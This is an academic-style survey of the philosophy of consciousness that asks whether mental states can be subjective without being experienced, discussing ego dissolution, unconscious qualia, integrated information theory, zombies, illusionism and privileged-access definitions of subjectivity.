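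Guillot's defence might be correct, but psychiatric reports can't confirm it. She infers that the patient's thought is for the patient from the fact that the patient can report it directly. Anyone who reports their own experience can report it directly, so no such report could count as evidence of an experience without for-me-ness.

### When the self disappears

Reports of ego dissolution, in which people say they lost all sense of themselves, raise the same problem. *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One* (Coseru, 2024) collects several. A psychiatrist, Philip Sullivan, described a kind of awareness after a car accident that had "no I as its subject and no content as its object". A man who took DMT said he became part of a bright light and was without self, thought or time. Some meditators say that in the end there was no "I" perceiving anything.

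Coseru is cautious about the meditators because they often belong to traditions that teach that consciousness is ultimately undivided, which may affect how they describe what happened. Sullivan's accident and the drug don't raise this problem to the same extent. But Coseru thinks even these experiences must have been present to someone, since a person can't undergo an experience, or report it later, unless it was given to him.

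Sullivan's ability to describe the episode afterwards doesn't settle whether it was present to him at the time. An automatic log on a ship can record a storm while the crew is asleep, and the captain can read about it in the morning. Sullivan's brain might similarly have stored information about an episode that wasn't present to him. A defender of the identity view could reply that such an episode wouldn't have been an experience, and that may be so.

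In *Being for no-one*, Letheby (2020) uses psychedelic experience to argue against the view that all conscious states involve self-consciousness. He argues that some defenders of this view have weakened the concept of for-me-ness so much that it no longer describes something people experience. In his view, this effectively concedes that a conscious state can lack self-consciousness. He also thinks evidence from altered states can help explain why people find it intuitive that their mental states are given to a subject, and that this explanation makes the intuition less trustworthy.

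Letheby's criticism is strong against the claim that a state is for someone merely because it occurs in her. It applies less clearly to Guillot, who says that for-me-ness is a felt awareness of the experience, though not of oneself. Reports of ego dissolution are good evidence that people can have experiences without me-ness, but weaker evidence that they can have them without for-me-ness, because someone who says he was absent may mean only that he wasn't aware of himself.

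If Letheby is right that some experiences are for nobody, the identity view is false, but there is still no example of a subjective state that isn't experienced.

### Unfelt qualities

Some philosophers think that qualitative character can occur unconsciously, which looks more promising for the separation claim. For example, a man with a headache might become absorbed in a film and not notice any pain for ten minutes, until the film ends and his head hurts as before. Perhaps the painful quality continued without his being conscious of it at all, though the pain may instead have stopped, or he may have gone on feeling it dimly.

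Coleman (2022), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, defends the possibility of unconscious mental qualities. He borrows a comparison with an old film reel, whose colours are still there when the projector is off. Mental qualities determine what a state is like when its subject is aware of it, but Coleman sees no reason why a state couldn't have them at other times. Rosenthal also believes in unconscious mental qualities, and identifies mental qualities by the roles they play in perception.

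Coleman thinks the arguments against qualities without consciousness are surprisingly weak. Galen Strawson compares such a quality to a bend in a branch without the branch. Coleman replies that many things other than branches can bend, and that Strawson assumes the point at issue, which is whether qualities can only be features of consciousness.

Searle objects that unconscious qualities would commit us to dualism, the view that the mind is something in addition to the physical world, because an unconscious brain contains only neurophysiological processes. But he believes that *conscious* qualities are features of the brain and don't lead to dualism. Coleman points out that Searle therefore needs a special reason to think unconscious qualities couldn't be features of the brain too, and says Searle never gives one.

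If Coleman is right, Kriegel's comparison with colour fails, since a state could have a bluish or painful quality without being for anyone. But this would show only that quality can occur without consciousness, not that subjectivity can. Coleman sets aside the question of whether experiences also have a for-me aspect. While the man is watching the film, his headache may have a painful quality, but the pain isn't present to him. When it becomes present to him again, he feels it. For-me-ness and experience stop and return together, as the identity view predicts.

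Rosenthal's position shows that the existence of unconscious qualities is compatible with the view that consciousness requires subjectivity. He thinks that a quality can occur unconsciously, but that a state becomes conscious only when its subject is aware of it as her own. Billon and Kriegel therefore include him among those who hold that view.

The unnoticed headache isn't an obvious case of private access either. Coleman is inclined to say that people can fully know mental qualities only from the first-person perspective, by being conscious of them. During the film the man isn't conscious of the painful quality, so he is no better placed to know about it than the person in the next seat.

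## Views on which every informational state is felt, or none is

The positions described so far allow that some of what goes on inside a person is felt and some is not. The man at the film may feel his headache again when the film ends, but he never feels his kidneys regulating his blood pressure. Two opposed groups of philosophers reject this division. One thinks that all information, or at least all mental information, is felt by something. The other thinks that none is felt in the philosophers' sense, although some seems to be. The separation claim apparently has no examples if the first group is right, whereas every subjective state is an example if the second is right, as long as "subjective" doesn't just mean "experienced".

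### Information from the inside

People's experiences correspond closely to the information their brains process. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, gives the example of colour. The colours people see vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system also analyses light along three axes. A scientist who knew only about the processing could work out which colours look alike but not how red looks, because someone with inverted colour experiences would find the same colours alike.

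Chalmers suggests that the correspondence exists because information has both a physical and a phenomenal aspect. By physical information he means roughly what this report means by "informational state." He states the boldest version of the idea in *The Conscious Mind* (1996): "Experience is information from the inside; physics is information from the outside."

In this slogan, "inside" refers to what a state is in itself, not to private access to it. Physics describes electric charge only by its effects on other things. Chalmers speculates that something must have those effects, and that its own nature may be phenomenal. On a more cautious version of his view, physical and phenomenal properties are separate, and laws of nature connect them.

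If *all* information has a phenomenal aspect, even a thermostat has a very simple experience, and a kidney presumably has one too. Chalmers replies that any experiences a stomach or a compact-disc player had would not amount to anything like a mind, because their information lacks the coherent structure of human cognition. Others object that most of what the brain does is plainly unconscious. Chalmers replies that this processing may be felt by other subjects inside the same brain. The person would have no more direct access to those subjects' experiences than to a stranger's.

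On this view, the state of the circuits that turn D.F.'s hand to match the slot would be felt, but not by D.F. Someone could still call it *her* state, because it represents the slot in relation to her and guides her hand. So a weaker version of the separation claim could be true even if all information is felt, because a state might be subjective for one system and experienced by another.

Chalmers leaves open whether the principle covers all information. He suggests that information may be felt only when a system amplifies it so that it can make a large difference to what happens, though he admits that much amplified information doesn't seem conscious. He also worries that the same brain process can be divided up in many slightly different ways. If each division counted, a single brain might contain many near-duplicates of the person, which he finds harder to believe than that a thermostat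 has an experience. Finally, he considers that simple systems may have only "protophenomenal" properties, which are ingredients of experience but not themselves experiences. The slogan would then be false of thermostats, because their information would have an inside that isn't felt.

Chalmers is much more confident that laws connect experience with the physical world than that experience is everywhere. Closer To Truth's *Chalmers's Double-Aspect Theory of Information* notes that such laws could exist even if the double-aspect theory is false.

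A theory can also connect experience with information without implying that experience is everywhere. Ukachoke (2026), in *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness*, proposes that consciousness is information in the pattern of signals, but only in certain neural circuits. The brain constantly monitors the level of sodium in the blood, for example, but there is nothing it is like to sense that level. This hypothesis brings back the division between felt and unfelt information, and with it the need to explain why only some circuits produce experience.

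### Experiences that people don't know they have

Bernardo Kastrup (2017), in *There Is an ‘Unconscious,’ but It May Well Be Conscious*, proposes that all mental processes may be experiences, and that people call some of them unconscious only because they can't report them. His claim is about minds, not information in general. He relies on Jonathan Schooler's distinction between having an experience and re-representing it, which means explicitly taking note of it. Kastrup believes that someone absorbed in a book feels the air passing through her nostrils without thinking about it, and that turning her attention to it adds the experience of knowing that she feels it. He also points out that dreamers seldom realise they are having an experience, yet hardly anyone doubts that they are.

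On Kastrup's account, an experience triggers knowledge of that experience, which directs attention back to the experience in a loop. He notes that back-and-forth signalling between brain regions accompanies reported experiences. In blindsight, damage to the visual cortex presumably interrupts this signalling. He concludes that patients may consciously see a moving object without knowing that they see it.

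The interrupted signalling fits the opposite conclusion equally well. If back-and-forth signalling is what turns visual processing into an experience, as some neuroscientists think, then the patient is right when he says he sees nothing. Kastrup argues that reports can't distinguish an unfelt state from one that is felt but not re-represented. That is a good reason not to assume that every unreported state is unfelt, but it doesn't show that such states are felt. Breathing and dreams are plausible examples of unnoticed experience, but Kastrup needs a further argument to extend the idea to *all* mental processes.

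Block's superblindsighter, who reports the line but denies seeing it, is a difficult case for Kastrup. Kastrup would have to say that the man can notice what his visual state represents but not the experience itself.

Kastrup's other explanation is that an experience may belong to a part of the mind that the person can't introspect. People with dissociative identity disorder have several distinct personalities, called alters, which control the body at different times. Morton Prince described a patient, Miss Beauchamp, whose alter Sally claimed to know Miss Beauchamp's thoughts as they occurred, rather than from memory afterwards. If Sally was right, one person had two streams of experience at once, and Kastrup suggests that everyone may have something similar. But the only evidence that Sally was conscious in the background is what she said when she was in control, and she may have been mistaken.

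Kastrup also cites a German woman with some alters who said they were blind and others who could see. Doctors found that the brain activity normally associated with sight was missing when a blind alter was in control and returned with a sighted one. Kastrup takes this to show how powerful dissociation can be. But the case doesn't support the idea of parallel experiences, because it suggests that much of the woman's visual processing had stopped, not that it continued for a sighted alter. Kastrup concedes that nobody can yet confirm that such parallel experiences occur.

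If he is right, no mental state can be both subjective and unexperienced. The woman who is angry with her sister would then feel her anger without knowing it, as Neisser also thinks. But he needs a way to tell which processes are mental without appealing to whether they are experienced. Otherwise, he could answer a counterexample such as D.F.'s visual state by saying that it isn't mental.

### Only the most integrated system

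Tononi's integrated information theory (2004) also allows for experience in very simple systems. Jonkisz borrowed his definition of information from it, but the theory requires more for consciousness than a system's ability to tell its states apart.

Integrated information theory begins with intrinsic information, the difference that a system's state makes to the system itself rather than what an observer could learn from it. Suppose an engineer connects two switches so that each moves to the position the other had a second ago. If the left switch is now up and the right one is down, then a second ago the left was down and the right was up. The pair's present state therefore picks out one of four possible earlier states, which is two bits of information (log₂ 4 = 2). Neither switch alone carries any information about its own earlier position, so both bits belong to the pair.

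Now suppose the engineer makes each switch keep its own position instead. If she looks at both, she can still work out the pair's earlier state, but each switch provides one of the two bits by itself. On an early version of the theory, integrated information (φ) is the information a whole system specifies beyond what its parts specify separately:

- switches that copy each other: φ = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits
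- switches that keep their own positions: φ = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits

The second pair has two bits of information for the engineer but none for itself as a whole. To calculate φ for a larger system, one divides it where the division makes the least difference. Later versions of the theory also count a state's effects on the system's future and use more complicated mathematics.

Many overlapping groups of neurons in a brain have some integrated information. According to the theory, a group is conscious only if it has more integrated information than every group it overlaps with. The many near-duplicates that worried Chalmers would therefore not be conscious, because they would overlap with the conscious group and have less integrated information.

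Information outside the conscious group still has effects. If the circuits that turn D.F.'s hand lie outside that group, the slot's angle affects her movements but isn't part of her experience. If those circuits carry signals in one direction only, their φ is zero and nothing feels the angle. If they contain feedback, they might form a small conscious system of their own.

A defender of the separation claim might point to groups whose integrated information falls just short of the maximum. This information makes a difference to the group itself, yet the group has no experience of its own. Supporters of the theory would reply that only the group at the maximum exists *for itself*, so the lesser group has no point of view from which its information could be available.

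This reply implies that a group of neurons can lose its point of view because of changes outside it, which is odd if having a point of view depends on the difference the group's states make to itself. Suppose the group has a φ of 10 and a larger group that includes it has a φ of 9. If connections elsewhere in the brain grow stronger and raise the larger group's φ to 11, the smaller group is no longer conscious in its own right, even if its neurons affect one another exactly as before.

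### The zombie

A zombie is a physical copy of a person that has no experiences. Chalmers illustrates the idea by imagining himself looking at trees through a window, eating a chocolate bar and feeling a dull ache in his shoulder. His zombie twin processes the same information, says the same things about the chocolate and can report his own internal states. The twin would also complain about his shoulder, but he would feel no ache.

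Chalmers thinks that zombies probably can't exist in the actual world. If laws of nature connect information with experience, any physical copy of him in this world would be conscious. He claims only that the description of a zombie, like that of a mile-high unicycle, contains no contradiction.

Chalmers supports this with an example from Block, in which the people of China each play the part of one neuron and communicate by radio to control a robot body. He suspects that this system would be conscious, but he thinks someone could deny this without contradiction. He argues that if the system's organisation doesn't logically guarantee experience, then replacing the people with neurons won't guarantee it either.

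A philosophical zombie has all of a person's informational states, including those that represent the person's own body and mental states, but no experience. If such a zombie is possible, none of this information is logically sufficient for experience.

### Illusionism

Illusionists think people are already much like zombies, but that Chalmers's description of zombies is misleading. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares phenomenal consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Someone who seems to see a spoon bend by itself could revise physics, look for an ordinary force that allows minds to bend spoons, or conclude that it was a trick and investigate how it was done. Frankish takes the third approach to consciousness. He believes experiences have no phenomenal properties, and that introspection misrepresents them as having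 some.

Daniel Dennett compares the illusion to icons on a computer screen. There is no folder inside the machine, but a person can organise her files by moving a picture of one. Frankish stresses that the comparison is limited, because nobody inside the brain is watching a screen. The illusion instead appears in what people think and say about their inner lives.

Frankish distinguishes three notions of qualia. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, introduces qualia as the ways things seem to people, with the example of how a glass of milk looks at sunset. Applied to the milk, the three notions are:

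- **Classic qualia.** The milk's look is a quality that belongs to the experience itself, apart from its relations to anything else. It is also private and impossible to put fully into words.
- **Diet qualia.** The milk's look is a real felt quality, but it needn't have any of those special features.
- **Zero qualia.** The experience has a physical property that typically makes introspection represent it as having a felt quality, although it has none.

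Frankish (2007) had already said in *Qualia*, a guest post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, that he understood the classic and zero notions of qualia but not the diet one. Many physicalists, who think that the mind is entirely physical, want something like diet qualia because they accept that experiences have a feel but deny that the feel is mysterious.

Frankish asks what remains of the feel once its privacy and other special features are gone. If a physicalist says it is whatever leads people to judge that the milk looks a certain way, she has described a zero quale. If she says there is also a real feel, she has to explain what it is and how it could be physical. Frankish doubts that she can do this without bringing back the features she gave up. He thinks physicalist theories of consciousness usually explain only why people would *judge* that their experiences have a feel.

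Some opponents of physicalism welcome this argument. *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* also denies any "stable middle ground" between anti-physicalism and illusionism. But a physicalist could reply that Frankish asks for too much. We can pick out experience by examples, as *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* does, without yet knowing its nature. If we can't yet say what the examples have in common, it doesn't follow that they share only zero qualia.

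Another of Frankish's arguments relies on zombies, which would insist as firmly as people do that they were conscious. Even anti-physicalists generally accept that physical causes can explain why people say they are conscious. If so, Frankish argues, people would say this whether or not they had phenomenal properties, so their saying it is no evidence that they have them. The argument is strongest against someone who thinks phenomenal properties are non-physical. A physicalist can reply that phenomenal properties are among the physical causes of what people say.

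In *No ghost, just a shell*, Kastrup (2020) objects that without experience, introspection too would happen "in the dark", and there would be no reason for its representations to seem like experiences. Frankish agrees that introspective representations aren't phenomenal, but he thinks they can still make people judge that they have phenomenal experiences. The two disagree about what seeming is. On one account, milk seems pink to a woman merely because she represents it as pink and is inclined to say so, which means it could also seem pink to a zombie. On the other, seeming is itself an experience, so an illusion of experience is impossible.

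Frankish also imagines the reverse of a zombie, a creature that has phenomenal properties but no introspective representations of them. It couldn't remember these properties, report them or respond to them emotionally. Kastrup would say this creature has experiences in the full sense, because re-representation only adds the knowledge that one is having them. Frankish thinks its experiences wouldn't be like anything *for it*.

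Other philosophers who reject phenomenal properties disagree about whether anyone is under the illusion that such properties exist. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism & Qualia Quietism*, denies that anyone is. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, accepts that there is an illusion, but thinks illusionists have to explain why their view strikes most people as absurd. He argues that existing illusionist theories probably can't explain this, and offers a new account of introspection that might.

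If illusionism is true, the separation claim follows easily, provided "subjective" means introspectible or perspectival. A toothache is then subjective but has no phenomenal properties, so it is as good an example as D.F.'s visual state. Illusionists still need to distinguish the two, because people with toothaches say they feel them, while D.F. says she can't see the slot's angle. They can say that introspection represents the toothache as having a feel and doesn't represent D.F.'s visual state at all. Frankish accepts that there is something it is like to have a toothache in this functional sense. The distinction between felt and unfelt states then becomes one between states that seem phenomenal and states that don't.

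Illusionism does not require any mysterious kind of privacy either. Frankish suggests in *Not Disillusioned* that people may have senses that monitor their own brain activity, much as proprioception monitors their limbs. This activity would be inner only in the sense that it is inside the body. People could be wrong about it, and zombies would know about theirs too.

### Is the zombie a subject?

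Someone's answer to this question depends on what she thinks makes a state subjective, and on whether she thinks zombies are possible.

| View | Is the zombie a subject? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All of an organism's information is subjective | Yes | If its world is a copy of ours, it has the same evolved body and personal history, so its information is individuated too |
| Subjectivity is identification-free self-reference | Yes | Its anger at its sister is about how she treated it |
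| Subjectivity is perspectival content | Yes | It represents the door as two metres ahead of itself |
| Subjectivity is for-me-ness, which is the same as experience | No | Nothing is present to it |
| Information has a phenomenal aspect by a law of nature | Not a subject of experience | It perceives and reports only in a functional sense, because its world lacks the law |
| All mental processes are experiences | No | Without experiences it has no mental processes |
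| Experience is maximally integrated information | There can be no zombie | A physical copy has the same integrated information, and so the same experience |
| Illusionism | Yes, as much as any person is | It has the same introspective mechanisms and the same illusion |

Jonkisz says that individuated information in action is conscious, so he would have to weaken that claim to allow that zombies are possible. Kriegel's theory implies that a zombie is conscious if its brain states represent themselves just as a person's do. Searle would deny that a zombie has any mental states, since none of its states could become conscious. Mitchell and Jennings define a subject by its relations, all of which a zombie has, so they would apparently have to call it a subject, though not an experiencing one.

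Integrated information theory rules out zombies that are physically identical to conscious people, but it allows for a computer that behaves exactly as a person does and has little or no experience. This could happen if the computer's parts affected one another in a way that produced very little integrated information.

Illusionism raises the question of why anyone's pain should matter if nobody is phenomenally conscious. In separate work on ethics, Kammerer argues that illusionists who think value depends on phenomenal consciousness may have to accept that much of what people care about doesn't matter, while those who deny the connection have to explain why it seemed so obvious. In *Ethics Without Sentience*, he argues that if the mind is physical, phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral importance, and that ethics should stop treating sentience as the test of who counts.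 On such a view, a dog with an injured paw might matter because it wants to be left alone and tries to keep its weight off the paw, whether or not it has phenomenal experience. Defenders of this view would still need to explain which wants and aversions matter, since a robot that backs away from a wall is also avoiding something.

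## Whether subjectivity can be defined without circularity

Whether a zombie, a robot or a sleeping man has subjective states depends largely on what "subjective" means, and explanations of the word tend to lead back to experience. Someone who asked for one might get these answers in turn:

1. A state is subjective if it is accessible only from a first-person perspective.
2. A first-person perspective is the perspective of a subject of experience.
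3. An experience is a state that someone has subjectively.

The last answer uses the word she asked about.

Few writers give all three answers, but one can assemble them from Jonkisz's 2021 paper. Jonkisz defines subjectivity as "availability limited to the internal perspective of a given organism-system". He says that knowledge of what an experience is like is "accessible only from within an experiencing system". He also reports that researchers often identify consciousness with "a totality of subjectively experienced states or qualities". These statements don't show that his definition is circular, because the second concerns only what experiences are like and the third describes other people's usage. But apart from the uniqueness that individuation produces, he says little about what makes a perspective internal.

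His 2016 paper contains a shorter circular definition. Jonkisz writes that an organism's informational states are "directly accessible only from its internal perspective, meaning only subjectively", and he explains "internal" as "i.e., subjective", so a subjective state is one accessible from a subjective perspective. He also quotes Christof Koch and Tononi, who describe integrated information as differences that matter to a system "from its intrinsic perspective, not relative to an observer". The quoted phrase distinguishes this perspective from an observer's but doesn't explain what makes it a perspective.

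Others start from experience and arrive at the first person. *Reducing the Phenomenal*, for example, holds that "the very idea of phenomenal consciousness is supposed to be a first-personal one".

Circular definitions can be harmless. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", anyone who knows one word can learn the other. But these definitions won't help settle a dispute about whether something could be large without being big. The dispute between the separation claim and the identity view is similar, because it is about whether a state could be subjective without being experienced.

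### A contradiction or a triviality

If we define a subjective state as one that is available to a subject of experience in experiencing it, then an unexperienced subjective state is a contradiction, and we can know that there are none without examining any patients.

If we leave experience out of the definition, a subjective state is just one that is available from within the system that has it. Even the state a thermostat is in when the room is cold qualifies. Subjectivity can then exist without experience, but only in the sense that some systems have internal states they don't feel, which almost everyone already believed.

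A reviewer of Jonkisz's 2021 paper asked him to explain "availability limited to the internal perspective" more fully, because his main conclusions depend on it. He answered by appealing to individuation, which avoids the contradiction. But uniqueness doesn't exclude thermostats or photodiodes.

The word "internal" is also a problem for a definition of subjectivity. Philosophers often draw the boundary between internal and external at the skull or the skin, but Katalin Farkas argues in *What Is Externalism?* that this is inadequate. She draws it differently in her later book, *The Subject's Point of View* (2008). According to Goldberg's review of the same title, Farkas counts two people as internally alike if things appear the same to both of them, and she explains this sameness by the felt properties of their experiences. A kidney's low-pressure state is internal if the word means "inside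 the skin". Defining "internal" as "part of how things appear to the subject" excludes the kidney's state but brings experience back into the definition.

A useful definition would therefore have to exclude thermostats and kidneys without mentioning experience. It would also have to avoid words like "perspective", "present" and "for" where they imply experience, as they easily can. If the definition is used to test the separation claim, it should leave open whether any of the states it covers are unfelt.

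### Knowing one's mind as nobody else can

One approach defines subjectivity by a special kind of knowledge. Farkas (2010), in *The Subject's Point of View*, a summary of her book, proposes that a person's mind contains exactly what that person knows in a way nobody else can, though others can know it in other ways. Farkas offers this as the mark of the mental, not as a definition of "subjective". But she also thinks the subject's point of view unites mental states, so it is natural to borrow her criterion to define subjectivity.

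Farkas defines the mind through Descartes's thought experiment about an evil demon. Suppose a demon deceives a woman about everything around her. The table she thinks is in front of her does not exist, and she may not even have a body. But she can still know that she seems to see something red, that her thigh hurts slightly, and that she would like an ice cream sundae. Farkas takes the woman's mind to be whatever she can still know about in this way.

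The criterion doesn't mention experience, and it handles the awkward cases well. A thermostat presumably doesn't know anything, and the woman is no better placed than her doctor to know about the pressure in her kidney.

It does mention a special way of knowing, however, and Franz Brentano saw that this could lead to another circle. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, quotes a passage in which Brentano says that people perceive mental phenomena only in inner consciousness. Brentano admits that this may seem to say little, since one would expect to explain inner perception as the perception of mental phenomena. He answers that inner perception is also distinguished by being immediately and infallibly evident. Because this describes inner perception without mentioning the mental, he can use inner perception to define the mental without circularity.

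Alston shows that philosophers have had several such descriptions in mind. Suppose a woman believes that she has a headache. Her access to the headache might be:

- **infallible**, if she couldn't believe this and be wrong;
- **indubitable**, if nobody could have any grounds for doubting her belief;
- **incorrigible**, if nobody else could ever show that she was wrong.

Saying that a belief cannot be false is a stronger claim than saying that there are no grounds for doubting it, because there might be no grounds for doubting a belief that happened to be false. Saying that there are no grounds for doubt is in turn stronger than saying that nobody could show the belief to be false, since there might still be some grounds for doubting such a belief.

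Alston distinguishes all of these from a mere inability to doubt. Small children often can't imagine that their parents are mistaken, but this doesn't make the children better informed. If the woman were confident about her headache only because she was similarly unable to doubt it, her confidence would give her no advantage over her doctor.

None of the three would be a good definition of subjectivity. *A privilegizált hozzáférés mint a mentális kritériuma* (Forrai 2010) gives the example of a jilted man who sincerely believes that he is morally outraged by his former girlfriend's behaviour, when he may simply be jealous. His friends might have reason to doubt him and could perhaps show that he was wrong, yet his jealousy is surely part of his point of view.

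Richard Rorty avoided such cases by applying incorrigibility only to thoughts and sensations. He called a belief incorrigible if no accepted procedure could make it rational to believe the opposite (Tortoreto 2024, *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility*). A sensation's status therefore depends on which procedures people accept. If doctors came to trust a brain scanner more than their patients' reports of pain, those reports would stop being incorrigible, though the pains might hurt as much as ever.

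Tortoreto tries to combine Rorty's view with Farkas's. His definition applies to beliefs in which a person ascribes to himself "a phenomenally aware occurrent state". No unfelt state could satisfy it, so this version makes the identity view true by definition.

Farkas herself rejects certainty as the mark of the mental. A woman can be certain that she exists or that she is identical to herself, though neither is a fact about her mind, and she can be wrong about a mental fact, such as whether she loves someone. In the abstract of a talk, Farkas also says there is good reason to deny that people's access to their own conscious states is infallible, incorrigible or omniscient, but she thinks it is still privileged compared with other people's access. In *The Boundaries of the Mind*, she similarly compares the mind with the rest of the world, because Descartes's demon seems to threaten a person's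 knowledge of tables and chairs but not her knowledge of her own thoughts.

Farkas therefore can't escape the circle as Brentano did. Tortoreto worries that she may not escape it at all, because a mental state might be defined as whatever people can introspect, and introspection as whatever reveals mental states. But Farkas can identify introspection without mentioning the mind. According to her, it is the only faculty that gives its user privileged access to what it reveals. Sight doesn't, because two people can look at the same cup. If she is right, one could in principle pick out introspection by checking, for each faculty, whether someone else could know the same thing in the same way. Whether bodily awareness would also meet this test is a separate problem.

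The criterion therefore avoids the circularity, but Farkas also makes claims about the facts that people know in this way. Forrai reports that in the second half of the book she identifies the mental with what is felt and depends on a perspective. Goldberg also reads her as holding that the facts that make up a person's perspective depend on the felt ones. Tortoreto mentions the suspicion that her theory is only "pseudo-epistemical", meaning that it is really about experience and not knowledge. He rejects this because he thinks the theory rests on the difference between a person's own access and other people's. If felt facts determine everything about a person's perspective, there can't be an unfelt subjective state. A defender of the separation claim can therefore borrow only her criterion about knowledge, which might allow such a state.

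### Which unfelt states does anyone know about?

The criterion excludes many states that a defender of the separation claim would like to include. In *Knowledge of the Unconscious*, the philosopher Colin McGinn writes that people don't know their unconscious minds the way they know their conscious ones and have to rely on inference. The woman who is angry with her sister might discover her anger by noticing that she hasn't returned any calls, and her friend could discover it the same way. D.F. could learn what her visual system registers about the slot by watching her hand, as the experimenter does.

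Ordinary beliefs and intentions are more promising. *The nature and reach of privileged access* (2008) gives the example of someone who believes that her cat is sitting on her lap. Many philosophers think that she normally has privileged access to this belief. She presumably still holds it while absorbed in a book, when she may not be consciously thinking about the cat. If someone wakes the sleeping man, he can likewise say at once, without evidence, that he has intended since Tuesday to visit his mother, while everyone else has to ask him. If a state is subjective when its owner *can* know about it in this way, the intention is subjective all night, although he isn't experiencing it. The separation claim is then true and fairly interesting, but only for states like this intention, not for the states that vision scientists study.

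Farkas can count the angry woman's anger as mental. According to Forrai, Farkas uses special access to identify *types* of mental state, and a type can have unconscious instances. Anger is a mental type because people can often know about their own anger through special access. The woman's anger belongs to this type even though she doesn't know about it.

Forrai isn't persuaded, and compares the proposal to saying that the mark of a philosopher is teaching in a philosophy department. Some philosophers don't, and it wouldn't help to reply that the mark still identifies the type. They are philosophers because of something they share with the ones who teach, so that shared feature is the real mark. Farkas could answer that reproduction is a mark of living things although many never reproduce. Forrai thinks the cases differ, because an animal that fails to reproduce has been unlucky, whereas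 people can be conscious of so few things at once that most of their beliefs and desires have to be unconscious at any given moment.

Using types to define subjectivity raises a further problem, because every state belongs to many types. D.F.'s state belongs to a type that people can introspect if we classify it as a visual perception of a slot, but not if we classify it as a signal that turns a hand. We would have to decide which classification matters before we could say whether her state was subjective. The type version also counts an unfelt state as subjective only because it resembles states that people know from within. Farkas accepts something like this, since she argues, drawing on Freud, that the idea of unconscious mental states depends on the idea of conscious ones.

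An epistemic definition of subjectivity can also be circular because the word "know" may presuppose experience. An engineer could give the robot at the door a component that monitors its distance register and corrects the entry when the sensor is faulty. If knowing something is just representing it reliably, the component gives the robot some knowledge of its own states, and the separation claim is easily true. Most people would say that the robot doesn't know anything. If their reason is that nothing is present to it, they think knowledge requires experience, and the definition isn't independent of experience. If their reason is that the robot can't use the information in reasoning or give it up when evidence counts against it, the definition remains independent, but a more capable robot might qualify.

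### Self-reference without experience

Neisser prefers to define subjectivity in terms of identification-free self-reference rather than inner awareness. This definition also avoids circularity, because one can explain how a state concerns its owner without saying that anyone feels it.

On its own, however, the definition is far too broad. A thermostat's state concerns the temperature *here*, where the thermostat is, without the thermostat needing to identify its location. Earlier we could exclude a kidney by requiring that a state help guide the whole organism. But extending that requirement to all systems doesn't exclude the thermostat, because it does only one thing, and the state that makes it do that guides the whole system.

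We could also require that a state's effects depend on what the rest of the system is doing. The smell of lemon sends a trained mouse to its bowl, but perhaps not if the mouse has just eaten or can hear a cat. A simple thermostat's cold-room state switches on the boiler regardless of anything else. A kidney might pass this test, since salt and nerve signals also affect how much renin it releases, but its state still doesn't guide the whole animal. Together, the two requirements exclude simple thermostats and kidneys without mentioning experience. The boundary will be vague, because a thermostat with a timer and a holiday setting is slightly more flexible than one without.

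D.F.'s visual state is a plausible example of a subjective state on this definition. It locates the slot relative to her and turns her hand, but only when she intends to post the card. It is less flexible than ordinary sight because she can't use it to describe the slot. If it is flexible enough, and if she really doesn't experience it, then the separation claim is true, and evidence about D.F. establishes it.

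A drawback of this definition is that subjectivity now looks like a weaker relative of access consciousness. Block's superblindsighter already illustrated access without experience, and under this definition the separation claim is a similar claim about less widely available states. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that a state could be *present to* a person without being felt. A sophisticated robot with several goals would also have subjective states under this definition, which may be acceptable, since the aim was only to exclude thermostats and kidneys.

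### Defining by example

Perhaps a definition by example would work better than a formula. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* that phenomenal consciousness can be defined this way, much as one can explain "furniture" by mentioning tables, chairs and lamps and ruling out doors, sinks and vacuum cleaners. His positive examples include the taste of a drink, a mental image of the Eiffel Tower, fear after a near-accident on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the disposition to answer "twenty-four" when asked what six times four is, and a visual display that appears for a few milliseconds before another display masks it. He defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

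Defining a term by example works only if one feature shared by the examples really is the most obvious. Schwitzgebel imagines teaching his eight-year-old daughter the word "rectangle" by drawing rectangles on the left of a page and other figures on the right. In principle, she could conclude that "rectangle" means a rectangular figure on the left. He assumes that children don't usually think that way, and asks his readers not to be too clever either.

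He also keeps disputed cases off both lists. Some researchers think people constantly feel their feet in their shoes, and others think this happens only when they pay attention. If he listed the unattended feeling as a positive example, his definition would take sides. For the same reason, he doesn't say that experiences are private or always involve awareness of oneself.

Schwitzgebel therefore explains experience without using the word "subjective", which removes the third step of the circle. But this helps the identity view more than the separation claim, because defenders of the identity view can now define "subjective" as "experienced" and explain "experienced" with his examples. That definition is not circular, and it still makes an unexperienced subjective state a contradiction.

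A defender of the separation claim could draw up a separate list of examples for "subjective". If he includes only cases that everybody accepts, such as pains, tastes and dreams, the most obvious thing they have in common is that people experience them. They may also share private access and perspectival content, but his readers, like the girl who has seen rectangles only on the left, couldn't tell from these examples which feature he means.

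He could break the tie by adding the sleeping man's intention and the woman's unnoticed anger to the positive examples, and the kidney's low-pressure state to the negative ones. The most obvious feature the positive examples share is then probably that they are states of somebody's mind. If "subjective" means "mental", the separation claim says that some mental states are unfelt, which many philosophers and psychologists already accept. If he also adds D.F.'s visual state, the obvious common feature becomes hard to identify, and someone who holds the identity view will reasonably ask why that state belongs on the list. The definition isn't circular, but the choice of examples has already decided whether a subjective state can be unfelt.

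### Leaving the word undefined

Block can't define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, but he doesn't think this prevents people from understanding it. Schwitzgebel agrees that the concept is basic, or "foundationally simple", which is partly why he uses examples to explain it. Every chain of definitions has to stop somewhere. If people already understand "experience", the circularity does no harm, and we can define "subjective" in terms of experience, as the identity view does, without defining experience further.

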